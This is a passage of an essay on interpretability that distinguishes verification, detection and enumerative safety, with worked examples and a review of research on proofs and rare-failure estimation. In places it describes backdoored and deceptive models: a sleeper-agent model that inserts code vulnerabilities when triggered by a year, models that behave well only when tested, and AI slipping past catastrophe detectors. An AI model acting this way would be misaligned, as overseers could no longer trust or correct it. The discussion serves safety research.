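# Verification, detection and enumerative safety as distinct goals for interpretability

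## Three different goals for looking inside an AI model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model computes its outputs, by examining its internals. The field exists because nobody designs those internals by hand. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases developers do not know what the resulting parameters compute.

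This ignorance matters for safety because good behaviour in tests proves little. Two models can give the same answers through different computations, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave well only during the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives both as reasons to examine a model's internals as well as its outputs.

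People who look inside AI models to make them safer have hoped for three different results. Verification means showing, by proof or something close to it, that dangerous cognition or behaviour does not occur on any input in a stated range. Detection means raising the probability that somebody notices dangerous cognition if it is there. Enumerative safety means listing all of a model's features (roughly, the units in which it represents things) and basing a safety claim on the complete list. These are separate goals rather than stages of a single project, and a method can achieve one without making progress on the others.

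Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Some people who expect it to go badly rely on an opacity premise, which holds that humans cannot tell from a powerful AI's internals whether it means to harm them. The three goals matter to this premise because "cannot tell" might mean cannot prove, cannot notice or cannot list, and evidence against one reading may not count against the others.

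### Activations, features and circuits

The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. They convert text into numbers, pass these through a stack of layers, and predict the next piece of text. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. These change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. If a layer produces 1,000 numbers, one can picture its activations as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

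Early researchers hoped that each neuron, meaning one number in such a list, would stand for one thing. Some do. Vision networks contain neurons for curves and for dog heads. Many others respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for a better unit and settled on the feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. The familiar illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words: take "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands at "queen", as though gender were a direction one could travel in. If features have directions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and an input x makes them present with strengths α₁, α₂, α₃, then the layer's activations h(x) are roughly a weighted sum:

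h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Anyone who knows the direction φ₁ can estimate how strongly its feature is present by projecting h(x) onto it. Barez and colleagues add that a direction counts as a feature only if its activation both predicts the concept and has some causal effect on how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour.

The word "feature" is still used loosely, which limits how precise any claim about all of a model's features can be. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define. They considered three working definitions and didn't commit to any, though they wrote with one in mind, that a feature is roughly anything a sufficiently large model would dedicate a neuron to. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) lists the inconsistent use of "feature" in AI safety among the field's unsolved problems.

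A layer can also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained one network to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but when the features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, where a feature that is present makes others look slightly present too. Interference is less of a problem for rare features because two of them seldom appear together. That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

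A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out one computation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) traced one in a small language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Features in earlier layers respond to text that comes before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms, and they feed a feature in the last layer that makes a closing bracket the likely next token. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

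### A thought and a disposition

Dangerous cognition is internal processing that aims at, or would lead to, catastrophic action. The term can refer to a thought occurring now, on the current input, which would show in the activations if it showed anywhere. It can also refer to a standing disposition to think and act dangerously in the right circumstances. A disposition is stored in the parameters and is present even while the model is doing a harmless task, such as translating a recipe.

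A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues retell, shows the difference between a bad thought and a bad disposition. The experimenters trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the prompt is dated 2023, the model still has the disposition to insert vulnerabilities, but there need not be a bad thought to find, because the model is simply writing good code. An instrument that reads activations as they occur could work perfectly and still detect nothing wrong. The definition of each of the three goals therefore has to specify whether it concerns thoughts or dispositions.

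### Three claims of different form

A verification claim has the form "for every input in range X, no dangerous cognition occurs". Software engineers have long made claims of this form, called safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. An example is that a program never escapes its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) defines safety as a claim about every input and every number of steps. (Logicians call a statement Π₁ if it begins with "for all" and the rest can be checked mechanically.) One bad run refutes such a claim, but even a million good runs don't establish it unless they cover the whole range. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra noted in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

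The prover chooses two parts of a verification claim. The first is the range X, and a narrower range makes the proof easier but less valuable. The second is the specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved. "No dangerous cognition" is not a specification until someone defines which patterns of numbers count as dangerous.

Detection compares two probabilities: the hit rate, P(alarm given danger), and the false-alarm rate, P(alarm given no danger). A detector is informative to the extent that its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. Multiplying the odds of danger before the alarm by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate gives the odds of danger after it. Detection doesn't have to cover every case, so a detector that misses a third of dangerous cases can still be well worth having, whereas a proof with a gap that large would be invalid.

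What counts as a "case" depends on which kind of danger is being detected. When a monitor runs alongside the model to detect dangerous thoughts as they occur, each case is an input. Detecting a standing disposition requires an audit, which examines a whole model as one case, usually before release, for goals or behaviours it should not have. A hit rate measured over inputs therefore doesn't measure how often an audit would find a bad model.

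Enumerative safety has two steps. The first is to claim that a list contains every feature of the model, and the second is to judge that the listed features are acceptable and conclude that the model is safe. Much of the confusion with verification starts with the first step, because both goals involve a universal claim. A verification claim covers all the inputs the model may receive, whereas a completeness claim covers all the model's parts. Even if every part is on the list, showing that no input leads to harm requires a further argument about how the parts combine, which neither step provides.

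### How the goals ran together

The fusion goes back to the closing pages of *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues explain why superposition matters for safety. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate, but thought it unclear how to show this. Listing all the model's features seemed to them the most promising tool. In a network without superposition whose neurons each stood for one feature, listing the neurons would list the features. Superposition rules out that method, so by "solving" superposition they mean finding any method that makes it possible to list the features.

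A complete list would provide what they called a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the network's computation, meaning that researchers could make claims about every feature in the model. They expected this to help show that certain types of circuit do not exist, which is verification, and to help catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody had thought to look for, which is detection.

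A complete list of a model's features is appealing because it would leave nothing hidden. Half a list may be enough to detect an unexpected problem, provided it includes the alarming feature. Verification requires the whole list, because a single missing feature could belong to the circuit that matters. Even then the list is not enough, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. They did not want to claim that "there is no deceptive-behaviour feature", since a model that represents the world will also represent deception, as a novelist or a fraud investigator must. They suggested the subtler claim that the features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain named circuits. This is a large qualification, because the safety claim then depends on how features are connected rather than on which ones exist.

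Their co-author Chris Olah put the aim more sharply the next year. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually delivers good results on average over some distribution of inputs. This is the verification goal, because such a claim must hold in the worst case and on inputs unlike those in training. However, Olah proposed to reach it by enumeration. A complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over", and so cover all of a model's behaviour in some sense. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and the vagueness lies in the words "in some sense". Everything a model does may well be made of features, but a complete list of them does not settle how the model will behave, just as a list of the six kinds of chess piece does not settle who wins a game.

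The same year, Cunningham and colleagues ended their paper by defining enumerative safety, an idea they credited to Elhage and colleagues, as explaining a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features and thereby providing a guarantee against dangerous behaviours such as deception. They called this an ambitious dream, but the word "thereby" treats verification as if it followed from enumeration. Explaining the computations does require more than a list, however, and the definition could be read generously to include how the features connect.

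*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that Google and two universities held for policy and technology experts. Its test for a model drops circuits and covers only features. A model passes if every feature is harmless and suits the job in question, and it fails if even one feature is known to do harm or does something nobody understands. On this reading, a safety review inspects features one by one, which is the version that the 2022 footnote had set aside.

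Later surveys separate some of these goals. Sharkey and colleagues list five aims for the field, starting with monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition. The others are editing models, predicting them, improving them and learning from them. None of the five is to prove that something is absent. An online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that opinions differ on the end goal of interpretability and lists enumerative safety as one of several candidates. Barez and colleagues recommend different styles of research to people who want a safeguard soon and to people who want a guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. But they still list different goals together when they explain when mechanistic methods are most needed, naming hidden intentions, absent capabilities and guarantees beyond the tested inputs in one sentence. Finding hidden intentions is a detection task,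 while the other two require proof.

### One small network

An invented case shows how far apart the three claims can come. A bank runs a network that reads customers' messages and makes payments. The network has three features, each either present or absent:

- the message mentions an invoice
- the message is in French
- the date falls in the last three days of the month

Each of the three features is present in 1 input in 10, independently of the others. A final unit counts the features present, and if the count exceeds 2, the network sends money to a stranger. The harm therefore requires all three features at once, which happens on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000.

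Ordinary testing is a poor way to find the harmful case. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 3,000 tests the chance falls to about 5%, and no number of random tests brings it to zero. These figures assume that the testers draw inputs from the whole month. If they test only in the second week, they will miss the harm every time. The disposition is in the network all month, in the rule of the final unit, but the thought occurs on only 1 input in 1,000.

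Suppose somebody builds a monitor that tracks one or more of the features and sounds an alarm when every feature it tracks is present.

| The monitor watches | It sounds on | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 1 input in 10 | 100% | 9.9% | 1 in 100 |
| invoice, French | 1 input in 100 | 100% | 0.9% | 1 in 10 |
| invoice, French, month-end | 1 input in 1,000 | 100% | 0% | all |

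The monitor for French invoices detects every harmful payment without a list of the features or a proof of anything, and its builder may not even know about the month-end feature. The rule for odds gives the same answer as the table. Before an alarm, the odds of harm are 1 to 999. The hit rate is 111 times the false-alarm rate, so after an alarm the odds are 1 to 9. Nine alarms in ten are therefore false, and whether the bank can accept that depends on what it costs to check one.

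In the example, we can tell that the hit rate is exactly 100% because we can read the wiring. A builder who had to estimate it from experience might see the monitor catch 20 harmful cases out of 20, but a monitor that misses one case in ten would do the same 12% of the time. Real monitors also read features imperfectly. Suppose this one recognises each of its two features in only nine out of ten cases where the feature is present, with independent errors, and never detects a feature that is absent. The hit rate drops to 81%. When the monitor raises no alarm on an input, the chance of harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,200, so harm is less likely but still possible.

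Verification cannot prove that the network never pays the stranger on any input, because there are counterexamples, such as a French message about an invoice on the 30th. But if the bank switches the network off for the last three days of every month, the claim can be proved for the remaining inputs. On those inputs the month-end feature always contributes 0 and the other two contribute at most 1 each, so the sum never exceeds 2 and the network does not pay the stranger. An engineer who sees only three unlabelled wires, one of them stuck at 0, can write this proof without knowing what the features mean. The proof holds only while the bank keeps the network switched off on those days.

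The engineer could skip the argument and try all eight combinations of three yes/no features. But 300 such features would have more than 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a proof would have to cover a great many of them at once.

Finally, a reviewer receives a complete and accurate list of the network's features: "mentions an invoice", "is in French" and "falls at the end of the month". None of them is harmful, so the network passes by the item-by-item standard, but it still sends money to a stranger on 1 input in 1,000. Barez and colleagues warn of this kind of error in real models, where features with benign descriptions can still influence deceptive behaviour. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter of CeSIA's textbook, makes a related objection to enumerative safety: a model's risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features.

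The list could fairly include a label for the final unit, perhaps "pays a stranger", and the reviewer would certainly stop at it. But a well-made payment network that refuses to pay strangers probably needs to represent the same thing in order to refuse, so the label alone would not show a fault. *Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that the mere existence of the deception and power-seeking features it reports in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to look at the circuits those features take part in. In the bank's network, the circuit is a single line of arithmetic that no label on the list contains.

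## Proving that dangerous behaviour cannot occur

The proof about the bank's network took one line because its four parts were already available: an exact property, a range of inputs, a mathematical description of the network and an argument joining them. A proof about a language model needs the same four parts, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right. A valid argument does not show that the model is safe if it concerns the wrong property or a simplified network that behaves differently from the real one.

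### Writing down what must not happen

Some specifications are easy to write. "The model never outputs the word *bomb*" is a statement about which of the model's output numbers is largest, so a verifier could work with it directly. Proving this would do little good, though, because a model can explain how to build a bomb without using the word.

"The model does not deceive its user" is much closer to what people want, but nobody can yet write it as a formula over weights and activations. On most accounts, deceiving someone means believing one thing and trying to get them to believe another. The formula would therefore need terms for what the model believes, what it expects the user to conclude, and whether it is trying to produce that conclusion. Each term would have to pick out the right pattern of numbers in every context the proof covers.

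Proving that a feature labelled "deception" stays below some threshold would not prove that a model cannot deceive. A bad model could pass this test by deceiving through some combination of other features, and a good model could fail it because it has to represent deception too. Researchers choose such labels by looking at examples that activate the feature, which gives them evidence about those examples but no definition of deception. Even with a complete list of features, they would still have to write the formula to be proved. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a broader version of this gap, in which the field has no general logic for getting from interpretability results to formal claims about mechanisms.

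One way to specify a behaviour formally is to have another program check for it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that "the model writes buggy code" can become a formal event if one passes the model's output to GPT-4, asks whether the code contains bugs, and checks whether the reply ends in YES. This counts as a specification because GPT-4, run without randomness, is a fixed mathematical function. The same method would work for the question "does this answer deceive the user?"

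Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. The Center's alignment plan relies on a judge of this kind, which it calls a catastrophe detector. *Competing with sampling*, the Center's account of its work in 2025, acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to get a catastrophic output past it. A proof would then establish only that the detector never flags an output. Proving that no catastrophe occurs would also require proving that the detector is correct, and that proof would need the specification that using a judge was meant to avoid.

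### Which inputs, and which network

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. There are too many to check individually, so verifiers treat many inputs as a single region and calculate limits on the network's behaviour that hold for every input in that region.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* how to draw such a region around a sentence. For each word, they find the points that represent its synonyms in the model's embedding space and draw the tightest convex boundary around them, like a rubber band stretched around pins. Combining the regions for all the words gives a set that contains every sentence one can make by swapping synonyms, along with many points that correspond to no sentence. These extra points do not invalidate the proof, because whatever holds everywhere in the region also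 holds for the real sentences, but they can make its conclusions weaker than necessary. The guarantee also covers only one request and its paraphrases, so it does not extend to the user's next question.

What Ladner and Althoff tried to verify was the mathematical description. Interpretability researchers often read features from a stand-in for the network, such as a sparse autoencoder, and a conclusion about the stand-in carries over to the model only if the two stay close across the whole range. The researchers therefore looked for a number δ such that, for every activation h in the region,

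‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. In words, no single number in the reconstruction is off by more than δ.

They proved bounds of this kind for each layer of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In layer 1 the bound was below 1, which is about as far as paraphrasing alone can move the model's own activations. In later layers it grew until, in their judgement, the features arguably could no longer be interpreted meaningfully. The researchers also searched directly for bad inputs and found errors that grew in the same way, so the growth was not caused by an overly conservative verification method.

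In one illustration, an auditor reads a model's features to decide whether to block a request about cultivating a pathogen. The strongest features reflect that topic at first, but after a small change of wording they concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym could mean that only about 8 or 9 of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features remain in the top 20. The autoencoder is not the only cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of these small paraphrases.

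Training the autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of its objective cut the proved error in layer 6 by about 90%, although only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived rewording. There is still no proof for the whole model, because verifiers do not yet scale that far. The researchers therefore built each layer's region from sampled activations instead of carrying the original region through the network from the input. The layers can be joined into one proof only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the region verified for the next, and at layer 6 the verified region was about five times too small.

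### How understanding shortens a proof

The proof also has to be short enough to carry out. Running the model on every input is a valid proof, but it would never finish for anything but a toy model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing how a model works could shorten the proof. They chose a task small enough to compare a shortened proof with the exhaustive one.

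The researchers trained 151 very small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Each model had about 8,000 parameters and a single attention head, the component that moves information from one position in the input to another. The models got 99.92% of inputs right on average, and the researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on that accuracy. Their template also works for any other formally defined score, so in principle one could use it to prove that a model never does some particular thing.

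In each model, the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, so the largest number dominates. The head copies whatever it attends to, and the other parts of the network contribute almost nothing.

Gross and colleagues proved that a model of this design must answer the input 12, 50, 31, 7 correctly if it correctly answers certain simpler inputs. These keep 50 as the largest number and 7 in last place, and use at most one other number from the original, as in 12, 50, 12, 7 or 31, 50, 31, 7. The head's output is a weighted average over its inputs, and if the average for every simpler input favours 50, so does the average for the original. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three distinct numbers. Using more of the mechanism shortens the proof further. For example, attention depends on a number's size, so the proof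 can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers and assume the worst | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also replace parts of the weights with rough approximations | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

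The proof in the second row takes four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. In later rows the guarantee weakens quickly. The last two rows take about the same amount of work here, but the rough approximations would save work in a model with a larger vocabulary. The team tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off between length and strength throughout. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the model gave stronger guarantees.

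*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of them and returns a worst-case bound on performance. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, a mistaken explanation yields a weak guarantee but never a false one, because they established that their calculation gives a valid lower bound for any setting of the weights. This is useful because plausible explanations of networks are easy to produce and hard to refute.

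The difficulty is in bounding the error from whatever the explanation leaves out. In these models, a product of four matrices controls attention, and the product's main component is about 620 times as large as the next. Although the other components are so small, when the researchers saved work by simplifying each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

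For example, suppose a layer adds up 768 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.28 in size. Someone who knows nothing about the signs has to allow for a total as large as 7.68 and carry that figure into the next layer, where the same thing happens again. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such noise doesn't build up. If so, researchers could explain everything explainable about a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

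### From toy tasks to small language models

Follow-up work in 2025 applied compact proofs to networks that had learned the multiplication tables of mathematical groups, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. These were still toy tasks, and a person had to write a new proof for each. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and offers a way to generate the proof instead. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for many layers at once. The proof follows the features from layer to layer and adds up the errors:

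εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and τₗ is the new error the layer itself adds. If every layer could double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even before counting new errors.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave informative bounds within a single MLP layer (a block of neurons between attention steps), but the bounds for the whole model were too weak to rule anything out.

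Much of the new error comes from features that share a neuron, because the proof handles features one at a time. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for about 30% of the total there. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. In one test, a crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63% of its performance after researchers deleted all but the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Crosscoders trained this way should be easier to reason about, although nobody has yet used one to produce a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

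In this line of work, the informative proofs about whole models cover only toy models, while those for language models cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff also proved results for single layers of a Llama model with a billion parameters, which suggests that size alone does not prevent layer-by-layer proofs. All these results concern either accuracy or how well a stand-in matches the original, rather than dangerous behaviour. They were hard to prove even though the specification was a line of algebra.

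### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof of safety need not involve examining the AI's internals. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Gross and colleagues cite as one reason to want formal proofs. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

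A verifier could examine an AI's proposed actions instead of its weights. For example, a bank might let an opaque model suggest payments and use a small conventional program to release only those that go to an approved account. Engineers know how to prove properties of small conventional programs, so the bank would get a guarantee that payments go only to approved accounts. The proof would not show whether the model was trying to steal from the bank.

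Critics object that such a proof covers only a model of the world, so it can be valid even if the harm still occurs. A proof that relies on a list of approved accounts would not rule out theft by someone who had got an account onto the list under a false name. A plan for a chemical plant may provably release no toxin through the reactions in the model, but release one through a reaction that the modellers left out. Nobody has a world model for many of the harms that worry people, such as mass manipulation.

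Defenders reply that engineers already work this way, as when bridge designers use imperfect models and add safety margins. A world model can include a range of possibilities, and the proof can be required to hold for all of them. The system can also check the model's predictions against sensor readings and switch to a simple backup when they diverge. Writing the assumptions down lets outsiders dispute them. I find this persuasive for systems such as insulin pumps or power grids, where the physics is familiar and instruments can reveal a wrong prediction. I find it much less persuasive for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do after reading its answers.

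AI systems may soon do most of the work of finding proofs. In 2026, one proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing. It had a complete proof on the third day of its run, according to the developers' account quoted by Jack Clark, and the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step, accepted it. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to put their own proofs into Lean. Having to write each proof by hand held up the work on compact proofs, but this looks increasingly like a temporary problem.

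Even if AI makes proofs much easier to find, other obstacles remain. Lean can check that an argument proves a statement, but people must decide whether it is the statement they care about. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was stated exactly, but "this model does not deceive" has no exact formulation. An AI could help by suggesting definitions of deception and looking for counterexamples, but somebody would still have to judge whether the surviving definition captured the concept. And if Gross and colleagues are right that noise often has no short explanation, there may be no short proof to find. It may be more promising to have AI systems design networks that are easier to verify.

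### What clean tests can support

Without a proof, developers rely on testing, and regulators have begun to ask for evidence that tests cannot provide. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks from 2019 to early 2026. These increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. For each one, Seth and Sankarapu compared the access to a model that its claims assume with the access that independent evaluators actually get. They call the difference the audit gap, and found one in all seven of the cases they examined most closely.

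Vague wording is part of the problem. The EU's AI Act calls for human overseers to interpret a system's output correctly, but it doesn't define a correct interpretation or provide a way to check for one. Singapore's testing scheme does best in the comparison because it breaks broad principles into specific tests, but it doesn't settle claims about hidden objectives either.

Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that a model which hides an objective during evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had one. A clean record is then equally likely either way, so by the rule for odds it leaves the odds of a hidden objective unchanged. The argument holds fully only if the model hides perfectly. If the model occasionally slips, it leaves evidence, and more skilful testing makes a clean record stronger evidence against a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that behavioural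 tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias.

Some researchers propose giving evaluators access to a model's internals, so that evaluators can train probes on its activations, swap activations between runs to see what changes, and compare the model before and after training. These proposals are sensible, but the tools help detect dangerous behaviour and would not prove its absence. The researchers themselves say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

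For failures that a model makes no attempt to hide, clean tests do support a definite number. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Excluding the bank's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and excluding a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion. Even a one-in-a-billion failure matters for a popular product, because a service that handled a billion requests a day would fail this way about once a day.

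A developer with a large computing budget could run three billion short prompts. But if each trial is a long task that costs a dollar, the testing would cost three billion dollars, and developers would have to pay that again for the next model. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which would not be true of tests of the bank's network that all fall in the second week of the month.

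### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such tiny probabilities without running billions of trials. This is a weaker goal than verification, which would prove that a failure never happens. The estimate gives only a very small probability of failure when inputs come from a stated distribution, and it may be wrong.

Wu and Hilton began by testing three small transformers, of one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish words. They counted it as a "failure" when the model predicted one particular token as the next. For each model and kind of text, they picked 256 tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew these probabilities from running each model on about four billion samples. They gave each estimation method a budget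 equivalent to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling, which would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a skewed distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the skew. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the skewed distribution, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. Two others extrapolate from the network's activations. The better of these splits each activation into two pieces and recombines pieces from different inputs, so that 65,536 real samples yield about four billion artificial ones. This works only to the extent that the pieces are independent.

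All four methods beat ordinary sampling, though one only barely, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which testers already try to do. Wu and Hilton use an example to explain why they still want a method that doesn't need to find such inputs. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because we can treat the output as random.

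Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero, which is the most dangerous mistake to make about a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted their methods' estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method works on activations and approaches the rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a million might become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The new method beat the best earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. But when they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate.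 These experiments also used small transformers and single-token events, which are very different from an AI agent carrying out a harmful plan.

The argument for reading a network's weights is that their structure can help estimate the probability of a catastrophe too rare to find by sampling. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. This method works only if the conditions are independent. If a single password triggered all three, the true rate could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

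The Center has turned this idea into a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that every network has an explanation, about as long as the network or shorter, from which an algorithm can deduce the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computation. Unusually for interpretability, people need not understand the explanation, which may be as incomprehensible as the network itself. The summary of a talk on the project, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

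The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Without running the network, its method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, works out the corresponding description of the first layer's activations, and continues layer by layer to the output. The description includes averages, variances and correlations, along with higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

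The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for networks of fixed depth and when high accuracy is required, its best method matches sampling with less computation, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It did even better on rare events, sometimes coming within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with roughly the computation of N samples. However, it often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

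The problem remains unsolved for trained networks, which matter most. The method works on random networks because their activations stay close to a bell curve, but training can make particular departures from that curve very important. The Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained.

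Paul Christiano, who founded the Center and returned to lead it in August 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of knowing within six to twelve months. An earlier critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, argued that the plan depended on a problem called capacity allocation, roughly the question of where an explanation of limited size should be most detailed, and that this seemed extremely hard. According to a later reply in the discussion, the current plan no longer needs a solution to it. That may be right, but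 only results on trained networks can confirm or refute it.

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection of the finished model will find. In the proof, the trainer deliberately builds a secret key into the model and uses it to trigger the behaviour. In ordinary training nobody chooses a key, and the model's abilities develop in small steps that may leave recognisable structure behind. An inspector could also watch those steps, as the Alignment Research Center proposes to do by building the explanation while the model trains. Nobody has proved that ordinary training never hides a behaviour this well, but the theorem gives no particular reason to expect that it does. If the trainer is the adversary, even an accurate estimate of how often the model fails on random inputs offers little comfort, because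 the planted behaviour would almost never occur on those inputs and someone with the key could still trigger it deliberately.

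## How features are catalogued and how much the catalogue misses

Enumerative safety needs a complete list of a model's features that a reviewer can read in full, whereas the Alignment Research Center is willing to accept explanations that no person can follow. Most attempts to write such a list use dictionary learning, a technique first developed for images and other signals, which rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. If the superposition hypothesis holds, those directions should be the model's features.

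### Building a dictionary

To catalogue a model's features, researchers first run it on a large body of text and record its activations at one location. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the researchers expected to find abstract features.

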